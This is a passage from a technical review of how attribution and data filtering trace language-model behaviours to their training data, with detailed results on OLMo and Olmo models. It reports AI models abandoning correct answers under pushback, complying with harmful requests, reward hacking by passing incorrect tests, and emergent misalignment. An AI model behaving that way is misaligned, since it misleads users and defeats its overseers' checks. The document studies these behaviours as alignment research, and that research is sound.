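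Gradient similarity did better at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while the same removal based on influence functions left accuracy at about 56%. The result on helpful pairs may be more relevant to tracing, because when the validation set consists of examples of an unwanted behavior, the pairs that taught the behavior "help" on it. However, the experiment used one small dataset, from which Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had removed the texts being summarized to save compute.

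The highest scores can also reflect quirks of the validation examples. Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by gradient similarity and split them into three equal groups. They then continued DPO on each group separately, using two small models. Training on the lowest-scoring group raised the loss on new pairs. The highest-scoring group lowered it at first, but it later rose, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle group lowered it steadily. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, so scores computed on a small stand-in model may not apply to the model under investigation.

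Kowal and colleagues also tested natural data, but for supervised fine-tuning. Training a Qwen model on a public set of human-written conversations raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training it on only the 5% of conversations that ranked safest on a simple activation score resulted in a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. The smaller amount of data may explain some of that difference, since the model's evil score generally rose with the number of conversations.

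### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri traced a natural behavior in OLMo 2 7B, a released language model and predecessor of Olmo 3, through all 378,341 preference pairs used in its DPO stage. The model's developers had sampled responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded response as the chosen one and a random other response as the rejected one.

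After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Goodfire, where Aranguri works, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Both the SFT and DPO models refuse the plain request, but the DPO model may comply if the user adds "(no more than 50 words)". Xiao and Aranguri measured the behavior on 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses to each. A language model judged 7.63% of the DPO model's responses harmful, compared with almost none of the SFT model's.

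To compute the activation scores, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that triggered the behavior only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the 150 activation differences into a single direction. Adding this direction to the SFT model's activations raised its harmful response rate from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction and had little effect on plain requests. This suggests the direction captured the specific behavior rather than harmfulness in general.

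They ranked all the pairs by activation similarity and by LESS, using the same 150 prompts for both. For a third ranking, a language model judged how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. Then they removed the top pairs, or switched their chosen and rejected labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each run.

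| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 switched | 12,000 switched | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation similarity | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores, about 8% of the dataset, cut the behavior by 63% and left math and instruction-following scores roughly unchanged. The top pairs were also a plausible cause, since many were harmful requests in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. In one such pair, a user asked for a medieval-style insult to someone called Tobi, and the chosen response provided it.

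Switching the labels of those 30,000 pairs lowered the rate from 7.63% to 1.66%, a 78% reduction and the lowest rate in the table. But switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so the fairer comparison is between 1.66% and 4.96%, which is still a large difference. Random switching may work partly by weakening DPO as a whole, since it also moved the model's math score and its rate of refusing safe requests back toward those of the SFT model. The instruction-following score didn't follow that pattern.

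Xiao and Aranguri also traced the behavior to the models that wrote the responses. For each model, they calculated the share of its chosen responses that appeared among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from the four models with the largest shares. This lowered the harmful rate to 2.33% when they scored pairs with the averaged activation direction, and to 1.17% when they scored each pair by its best match among the 150 separate directions. In the second case, the four models were two InternLM models, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o.

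The 1.17% rate is the lowest in the study, but reaching it required removing much more data. Those four models had written the chosen responses in about 92,600 pairs, or 24% of the dataset, and the removal also covered pairs in which they had written only the rejected response. Removing the four models selected by LESS, which had written 13% of the chosen responses, gave a rate of 3.28%, and removing the four selected by the toxicity judge, which had written 8.5%, gave 3.03%. The activation methods may have done better here partly because they removed more data. Xiao and Aranguri report no run that removed four random source models.

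### Why LESS did better on small removals

LESS did better than activation similarity when Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs (3.75% against 5.13%) but worse when they removed 30,000 (5.78% against 2.86%). They hypothesize that gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to a particular pair, work well for pairs that closely resemble the examples but become noisy for less similar ones. They suggest that activation similarity stays informative further down the ranking because it captures what a response means. They did not test this explanation directly.

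Noise doesn't fully explain the numbers. The 30,000 pairs removed using LESS include the 12,000 whose removal cut the rate to 3.10%. Removing random pairs has little effect, so if the other 18,000 had been chosen arbitrarily, the rate should have stayed near 3.10%, but it rose to 5.78%. Those 18,000 may have included many pairs that taught the model to refuse. Some of the rise could also be chance, because each figure comes from one training run and the random-removal runs ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%.

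The switching results are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Switching the same 30,000 LESS pairs gave 2.51%, no worse than switching 12,000. With activation scores, switching 12,000 pairs had almost no effect, while switching 30,000 had the largest effect of all. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a model needs a minimum number of correctly labeled pairs to overcome the mislabeled ones, but with LESS, switching 12,000 pairs produced most of the reduction.

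At 3,000 pairs, the toxicity judge did slightly better than either method (3.48%). Reading the responses was enough to find the most obvious offending pairs. An investigator who already suspects what such pairs look like may not need a model's gradients or activations to find the worst of them.

### What the retraining check shows

A retraining check removes the items that an attribution method identifies as causes of a behavior, repeats the training, and compares the result with that of removing the same number of random items. It is the strongest evidence in these studies because it measures the effect that the scores only estimate. High-scoring pairs can look like a plausible cause without being one, and a method that finds planted labels may fail on natural ones. The LESS scores did not indicate that removing 30,000 pairs would work less well than removing 12,000.

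The check suits DPO particularly well because replay and recollection give the same result when the developer collects all the pairs in advance. Xiao and Aranguri also tested the retrained models on prompts from real users instead of the artificial prompts they used for scoring, so the improvement was probably not limited to the artificial prompts.

However, the check tests the removed pairs only as a set. If 5,000 of the 30,000 pairs caused the whole effect, the result would look the same. Outsiders also need a release as complete as OLMo's to run the check. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports that Goodfire has used this openness to develop a way to predict which behaviors preference training will strengthen or suppress.

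Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to test only one behavior in one model family, which leaves a good deal untested. Their choice of behavior may also have favored activation scores, because they found it by grouping test prompts and training pairs by activation similarity and so already knew it had close matches in the data by that measure. In the same search, they also found heavier use of bold text and longer replies to greetings, but they didn't retrain to test the causes of either. They found a similar compliance problem in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and greater susceptibility to harmful role-play in Olmo 3, again without retraining to check.

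The source of harmful compliance is also unusually easy to recognize, because a pair that favors compliance over refusal is obviously wrong. Other habits may have no such pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applied the same activation method to sycophancy in Olmo 3 and found that removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect. The forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning, where filtering by activation scores, gradient scores and language-model judges all failed to beat random removal on most of the OLMo behaviors tested.

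## Behaviors with no small set of source examples

Filtering works only if a small set of training examples causes the behavior. Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 seems to be one such case, since removing 8% of the preference pairs got rid of most of it. But a behavior can also come from a diffuse signal, where examples across much of the dataset each contribute a little.

Suppose two datasets of 100,000 pairs each raise the rate of a habit from 10% to 30%. In the first, 5,000 pairs cause the whole increase. In the second, every pair contributes equally and the contributions add up. An investigator with perfect attribution scores removes the top 10,000 pairs from each and retrains. The rate falls to 10% with the first dataset but only to 28% with the second, which is no better than removing 10,000 pairs at random. More accurate scores wouldn't help, because the pairs in the second dataset should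 all have the same score.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B looks like a case of this kind. Blank and colleagues asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study gets right at first, so differences in knowledge don't affect the comparison. After each correct answer, they pushed back with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophantic agreement rate, which is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons, was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RL.

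None of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs openly shows this behavior. Only 4% have more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both responses do what the user asks, and the chosen one is simply better. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs one by one would expect them to make the model slightly less sycophantic.

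Blank and colleagues used activation similarity to choose 60,000 pairs to remove, about 23% of the data, but removing them had little effect. They then ranked pairs by logit-linear selection, which measures how much a system prompt about yielding to social pressure raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With Olmo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. The method did work on an older preference dataset.

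They also trained on random samples of different sizes from the half of the data where one large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and one small Qwen model wrote every rejected one.

| Pairs used | None | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

Cutting the data from 100,000 pairs to 75,000 lowers the rate by only 2 points, so a filter that is little better than chance has almost no effect even if it removes a quarter of the pairs. But the table does not prove that the signal is diffuse. If 5,000 special pairs were hidden among the 125,000 in that half, a random 75,000 would include about 3,000 of them, which might be enough to teach the behavior. A perfect filter would still work in that case. The argument for a diffuse signal therefore also depends on the two failed searches,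 and a better search could overturn it.

### Tracing the behavior to the models that wrote the data

Blank and colleagues had more success when they looked at which models wrote the responses. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gives in to pushback 13.6% of the time, and the 0.6-billion-parameter one does so 0.6% of the time. Training only on the half of the data with responses from these two models produced a model that gave in 35% of the time (38% in the paper's appendix). Training only on the other main part, for which GPT-4.1 picked the responses from a pool of 23 models, produced a rate of 21%.

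The DPO loss suggests how neutral text could transmit the difference. When one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$. Training then favors whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. If the student generalizes from this, it moves toward $C$ and away from $R$ in situations that the dataset never covers, including arguments with users.

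To test the idea, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts, generated new responses with nine models from three families, and trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers. They predicted each student's sycophancy from $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two teachers' sycophantic agreement rates. This measure explained 76% of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$). Based on a line through the rates in the appendix, student sycophancy rises by about 4.4 percentage points each time the ratio doubles.

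Reversing the labels on the original two Qwen teachers, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, cut the student's rate from 35% to 0.6%. This isn't a usable fix, because training on the reversed labels also made the model write like a much weaker one. Its accuracy on the full set of exam questions fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer. It also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

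The teachers differ in more than sycophancy, too. In most of the pairs, the more sycophantic teacher is also the larger one. A line fitted to the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' parameter counts, using the same rates from the appendix, gives an $R^2$ of about 0.82, so size predicts the result at least as well. Two pairs of teachers help separate the explanations, and they disagree:

| Teachers | More sycophantic | Student's rate, larger model chosen | Student's rate, smaller model chosen |
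|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B and 4B | 4B, slightly (6.7% against 5.3%) | 24.5% | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B and 7B | 7B (46.4% against 27.1%) | 11.9% | 17.9% |

The behavior tracks teacher size in the Qwen students and teacher sycophancy in the OLMo 2 students. The experiments establish that the choice of teachers causes the behavior, but leave some doubt about which property of the teachers matters.

A test on another model supports the causal claim. Tülu 3 8B, an earlier open model from the same institute, became slightly less sycophantic during its own DPO stage (11.4% to 7.0%). When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, sycophancy rose to 27.0%. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses also matters. Olmo 3 reached only 21% when SFT trained it to imitate the chosen responses, but between 32% and 45% with six other training methods that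 use both kinds.

An investigator can therefore sometimes trace a behavior to a data source even when they can't trace it to single examples. A dataset has far fewer sources than pairs, so they can test each source by retraining, as they can with reward terms. Replacing a source's responses is a cleaner test than deleting them, because the prompts and the amount of data stay the same. It requires records of which model wrote each response.

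### Does sycophancy start earlier?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that pretraining and SFT are the main sources of sycophancy. The paper measures sycophancy on three benchmarks after every training stage of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

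Both studies tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, so their results can go side by side.

| Test of Olmo 3 7B | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank: pushback that names no other answer | – | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank: pushback that names a wrong answer | – | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Yang: SycEval, pushback on math and medical answers | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
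| Yang: agreement with the user's opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Yang: ELEPHANT, flattering or evasive personal advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the wording of the pushback. In SycEval, the user always proposes a particular wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges of that kind, and the SFT model gave in almost every time, so DPO could hardly increase the rate. They argue that the choice of challenges doesn't affect their findings because it mostly preserves the ranking of models, but it does affect this comparison, since the increase from SFT to DPO disappears. Their result is about whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects without proposing another.

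Both studies also found that Tülu 3's DPO stage lowered the rate of abandoned answers, from 11.4% to 7.0% in one and from 50.9% to 45.1% in the other. This fits the view that the particular preference data matter more than whether preference training is used.

The 92% figure understates the importance of the later stages. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignores the user's views would score about 50%. Measured from that baseline, Olmo 3's SFT model has 68% of the final model's excess agreement, and RL produces the largest single increase, 11.7 points. Averages also hide larger changes on some posts. The ELEPHANT score rose by only 4 points during DPO, but on posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, the share of responses that validated the poster rose from 74.0% to 87.6%.

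To find out where sycophancy comes from, Yang and colleagues extracted a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly the training data aligned with it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but Olmo 3 saw about 17 times as many SFT examples. This measurement is weaker evidence than retraining. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so the number of examples is a poor guide to its effect. Chosen responses scored slightly higher than rejected ones in Olmo 3, by 0.020 on average, but the gap was just as large in Tülu 3, where DPO made the model less likely to abandon its answers.

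The two papers are compatible if each claim is limited to what its experiments support. Olmo 3 already showed several forms of sycophancy before DPO, and its DPO data then caused a large increase in one of these forms. A full account might have to go further back, because Yang and colleagues note that frontier models wrote much of the SFT data and had been through preference training themselves.

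Neither paper shows that human annotators are at fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a bias toward flattery in three human preference datasets. People preferred the more agreeable response somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

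### Filtering supervised fine-tuning data

Filtering has also failed on a wider range of behaviors. Rosser and Lee, whose forum post on data filtering came up in the previous section, began with Olmo 3 7B as it was before SFT. They trained a LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of its SFT data, about 25,000 examples, and picked seven behaviors that appeared or grew:

- using bold text and other formatting
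- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

The researchers ranked the examples for each behavior using four methods: an approximate influence function called EK-FAC, activation similarity, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), and a language-model judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Except for refusal, this mostly had no more effect than removing random examples. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly, and the model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

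Some of the failures are hard to explain if the behavior comes from a few examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples pair the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% of all examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the model used bold text in just as many of its responses.

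The same methods worked when the source was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half of the mixture according to each ranking and retrained.

| Ranking | Risky examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
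| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the risky examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the planted behavior. This makes it less likely that faulty code caused the earlier failures. However, the planted test was much easier because half of the data caused the behavior, the investigators removed exactly half, and the examples were recognizably bad advice.

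### Taught thinly or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. SFT may teach the behaviors through small contributions from nearly all the examples. Alternatively, the model may have learned them earlier as part of an assistant persona, a bundle of traits that almost any assistant-style training may bring out together. In that case, the source of the behaviors is not in the SFT data.

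Training on coding problems alone brought out all the behaviors except refusal, though formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker. Both explanations can account for this, since coding answers might carry faint traces of each trait or might activate the persona. Rosser and Lee lean toward the persona explanation. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through mid-training on 100 billion tokens that include instructions, reasoning traces and an older assistant dataset, so it has already been trained on examples of many assistants' behavior. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with just "Okay," it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared.

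If the persona forms during mid-training, filtering should work better on a model that skipped that stage. Rosser and Lee tested this for two behaviors and found that filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but the model still picked up mostly the same habits after longer training.

Refusal behaves differently in all these tests. Coding data didn't teach it, starting with "Okay" didn't bring it out, and filtering reduced it. It came back when the examples that ranked highest for refusal were added to the coding data. SFT itself seems to teach refusal, through examples that an investigator can find. Validating feelings is in between, because the mid-trained model rarely does it unprompted but filtering the SFT data still fails. Diffuse teaching may better explain that habit, while the persona may better explain others.

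Research on emergent misalignment gives the persona explanation some independent support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthens internal features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters. Strengthening one such feature directly in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its responses misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. They also searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. A document can therefore have a high activation score because it closely matches a behavior, even if training on it would not cause that behavior.

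The small scale of Rosser and Lee's setup limits how far their results apply. A LoRA adapter trained on 1% of the data may not spread or concentrate a behavior the way full training does. Their fine-tuned model also gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model and 14.5% for the model before SFT. Part of what they measured as a new behavior may therefore be the model learning to answer questions at all. They also used a judge prompt that fit some behaviors poorly. For every behavior, they instructed the judge to ignore the topic and look for signs of compliance, deference and hedging, which have little to do with bold text.

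### Traits learned from examples that don't show them

Two results from 2025 show that a trait can pass to a model through training data that contain no example of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the first, called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student model on the sequences, and the student began naming cats as its favorite animal. A person or a judge model reading the examples would find nothing about cats to remove.

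The effect is fragile, at least in open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how many weights the adapter has. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also mostly depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. At rank 32, removing the prompt for the test lowered the rate from 50% to 13%.

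This makes subliminal learning a poor general explanation for diffuse signals. Blank and colleagues, for example, kept Olmo 3's own DPO settings. Subliminal learning could matter more for Rosser and Lee, who used rank-64 adapters. At that rank, preferences for eagles, owls and wolves passed most strongly to the Qwen model. But Nief and colleagues couldn't check the strongest original results, which Cloud and colleagues obtained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

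Subliminal learning also shows that a signal can be spread over many examples but concentrated in a few places within them. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who located the tokens where the teacher and student would have made different predictions. When training skipped those tokens, the student did not acquire the trait. Deleting whole examples to get the same result would also have removed a lot of harmless text.

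The second result concerns reward hacking, here meaning writing code that passes an incorrect test instead of solving the problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout asked a model to solve coding tasks under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They kept only the honest solutions and trained the model on them with the prompt removed. Although every final answer in the training data was correct, the model became more likely to hack, even on tasks of the same kind as those in training.

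However, half of the reasoning traces that precede the answers mention a test case, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that one of the tests is wrong. Training on these traces may have strengthened a habit of thinking about tests, which later led to hacks. A reward based only on the final answer would give all these solutions the maximum score, so an investigator looking for low-scoring rollouts would find none. The prompt that produced the solutions is a better clue, but it no longer appears anywhere in the training data.

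## Scoring rollouts by their influence, and testing the scores

The attribution scores in the last two sections ranked items in datasets that existed before training. In RL, the model generates its rollouts during training and learns from each one only once or a few times, so a rollout's score has to refer to the model as it was when it trained on that rollout. Most methods of this kind build on TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020.

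### TracIn

At each update in a training run, TracIn estimates how much each item in the batch changed some quantity $f$. An investigator could trace a behavior by letting $f$ be the log-probability of a response that shows it.

Suppose update $j$ uses plain gradient descent on a batch $B_j$, with learning rate $\eta_j$. Each item $i$ pushes the weights in the direction $g_i = -\nabla \ell_i(\theta_j)$, which lowers that item's own loss fastest. The update adds up the pushes:

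$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j + \eta_j \sum_{i \in B_j} g_i$$

If the step is small, the change in $f$ is roughly its slope times the distance moved. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot (\theta_{j+1} - \theta_j) = \eta_j \sum_{i \in B_j} \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot g_i$$

The sum on the right has one part for each item, and that part is the item's share of the change. If the model trains on an item several times, its score is the total over those updates:

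$$\mathrm{TracIn}(i) = \sum_{j:\, i \in B_j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot g_i(\theta_j)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights. Let $f$ be the log-probability of a goblin metaphor, with gradient (3, 1), and let the learning rate be 0.01.

| Rollout | Push on the two weights | Dot product with (3, 1) | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 6 | +0.06 |
| B | (0, −4) | −4 | −0.04 |
| C | (1, −3) | 0 | 0 |

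The three scores add up to 0.02, so this update makes the metaphor about 2% more probable. Rollout C moves the weights further than A does, but at right angles to the direction that makes the goblin metaphor more probable. The score also depends on how far a rollout moves the weights. If A moved them twice as far in the same direction, its score would double.

TracIn counts only the immediate effect of each update. The score doesn't reflect whether a rollout's effect fades or grows as training continues. It also leaves out the rollout's effect on later rollouts, which is the difference between replay and recollection. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers such as AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that, in supervised training, a version of the method built for AdamW corrected the largest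 error due to training configuration, and that the remaining error depended mainly on the learning rate and the length of training. These findings haven't been tested in RL.

### One round of PPO

Hu, Wu and colleagues applied TracIn to PPO in *A Snapshot of Influence*. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, rather than comparing rollouts within a group. An action's advantage estimates how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. In each round of training, the model fills a buffer with new experience, trains on it for several passes, then discards it. In their games and simulators, the buffer held 2,048 records, each describing one action in one situation, and the model made ten passes.

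They scored each record by its effect on the updates within its own round. This avoids having to follow the effect through all the later data, but it means that the score explains only the next checkpoint. They used two targets:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A(s,a)\big]$$

- $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$.
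- $\hat A(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage of that action.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}$ is an average over the records in the same buffer.

The action target is for explaining a particular behavior. The return target is a proxy for the total reward, which is too noisy to use directly. The return target rises when the model makes better-than-average actions more probable.

At the start of a round, the gradient of the return target is the average push that the records' advantages give the model. A record's score on this target therefore measures how well its push agrees with the rest of the buffer. This score is useful for finding bad training data but much less useful for tracing a habit. In the earlier GRPO example, the correct physics answer with a goblin metaphor earned the most reward, so scoring rollouts by return would probably rate it as good data.

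### Harmful records and the three phases of a behavior

The records with the most negative scores on the return target had inaccurate advantage estimates. In the navigation game FrozenLake, these records included poor moves with positive advantages and good moves with negative ones. In a second navigation game, the agent turned away from the goal and still got a positive advantage. Hu and colleagues checked the FrozenLake estimates by continuing the game many times from the same positions and averaging the results. Many of the most harmful records had an advantage estimate with the wrong sign, and the error was often large.

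This suggests a simpler filter that compares the two advantage estimates and needs no gradients. It worked about as well as the influence scores in FrozenLake but made training worse in the other game. The agent rarely visited the same position twice in that game, so the comparison estimates may have been too noisy.

Hu and colleagues used the action target to trace how an agent in a highway simulator learned to slow down behind another car, and they found three phases.

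1. At first, the highest-scoring records were ones in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
2. Later, the highest-scoring records came from situations like the target one, with a car close ahead.
3. As learning leveled off, most scores fell close to zero and noise dominated the ranking.

To measure the change, they linked records from similar situations and calculated how much the scores differed across the links:

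$$\text{roughness} = \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,(\tilde I_i - \tilde I_j)^2}{\sum w_{ij}}$$

Here $\tilde I_i$ is record $i$'s score, scaled so that the largest score is 1, and $w_{ij}$ is larger for more similar situations. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The pattern was the same in Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a jointed arm.

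If language models behave similarly, the scores would depend heavily on when an investigator computes them. Scores computed early in training would pick out almost any rollout that was rewarded for the behavior, and scores computed after the habit has formed would be mostly noise. But these agents were tiny networks, most with two layers of 64 units, and nobody has shown that a verbal habit goes through the same phases.

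### What filtering achieved

Hu and colleagues tested the scores by removing records with negative influence on return and training on the rest. In single rounds, this filtering mostly improved the agent, while removing a similar number of records at random mostly made it worse. When they filtered every round, agents in six environments needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO.

Removing every negative record often helped less than removing only the worst ones. In a lunar landing game, removing the worst 12.5% of negative records cut the number of rounds by 28% on average, but removing all of them cut it by only 9%. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because individual influences don't simply add up. They tried several percentages and reported the best one for each environment, so the headline reductions are somewhat optimistic.

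The researchers also tried the method on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model continued prompts from a dataset of toxic text, and a classifier rewarded continuations that weren't toxic. Each record was now a whole prompt and its continuation. After each round of sampling, the researchers dropped the continuations with negative scores, which were roughly half of them. The filtered run matched ordinary PPO's peak in about a third as many rounds. Its model also produced less toxic text on a different set of prompts, as judged by a different classifier.

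The choice of target also mattered here. The figures above come from a target that weights each continuation by the advantage at its last token, which receives the classifier's reward. With the original return target, training improved faster at first but leveled off at about the same point as ordinary PPO.

The benefit may also depend on the training setup. In a later toxicity experiment on the same model, Liu and colleagues found that filtering with these scores gave a learning curve similar to ordinary PPO's, with only slightly faster learning. They discarded 10% of the data instead of about half and used smaller batches.

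### Three related methods

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores whole rollouts from language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, influence-guided PPO, computes each score by comparing the rollout's gradient with the gradient for imitating a validation set of human-preferred solutions. The method discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores.

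The method significantly improved on the comparison methods in 36 of 45 tests. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 68.3% of its sampled answers to grade-school math problems right, compared with 55.7% after ordinary PPO. Shu and colleagues also tried discarding a random half of the rollouts on their smallest model, and the results were worse. However, their error bars come from running each trained model five times, which seems to capture chance in the answers but not differences between training runs. The method also uses the validation solutions, which ordinary PPO and random filtering do not, so some of the gain may come from those solutions.

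Shu and colleagues also looked at what the method discarded. They used GPT-4o to check the rollouts with correct math answers for faulty logic, nonsense and skipped steps. For the Llama model, GPT-4o found one of these flaws in about 29% of the rollouts with negative scores and 12% of those with positive scores. The scores therefore reflect something about the quality of the reasoning that a reward based on the final answer would miss, although most of the correct rollouts with negative scores had none of the three flaws.

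They chose PPO over GRPO because removing a rollout under GRPO also changes the advantages of the others in its group, so the removed rollout's gradient alone doesn't capture the effect of removing it.

*Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing a training example would affect the final training reward. Its method, RFT-Inf, works back through the updates with first-order approximations. The resulting score measures how well the example's gradient agrees with the average gradient across all examples, which is close to the return target in *A Snapshot of Influence*. As evidence, the paper reports higher rewards and faster convergence. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses influence to select RL training data.

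*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to a direct test. It defines its target using rollouts from a later, better version of the model, and accounts for how an item's effect changes as training continues. It then removes items, retrains on the stored data, and reports a strong correlation between the scores and the results. Because the retraining replays stored data, this correlation supports the scores only as estimates of the effect of removing items from such a replay.

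| Method | What gets a score | Target | Evidence for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Snapshot of Influence* | One record from the current round | An action, or estimated return | Better training than with random filtering |
| Influence-guided PPO | One rollout from the current round | Imitation of validation solutions | Higher accuracy, and fewer flaws in the rollouts it keeps |
| RFT-Inf | A training example | Final training reward | Higher reward and faster convergence |
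| Replay-based leave-one-out | One record from a stored run | Return under a later, better model | Correlation with retraining on stored data |

### Why better training is weak evidence about causes

Most of this evidence concerns whether filtering helps a model learn, but tracing a habit requires knowing whether the highest-scoring rollouts taught the model that habit. A filter can be useful even if most of its individual scores are wrong, as long as the data it removes are somewhat worse on average than the data it keeps.

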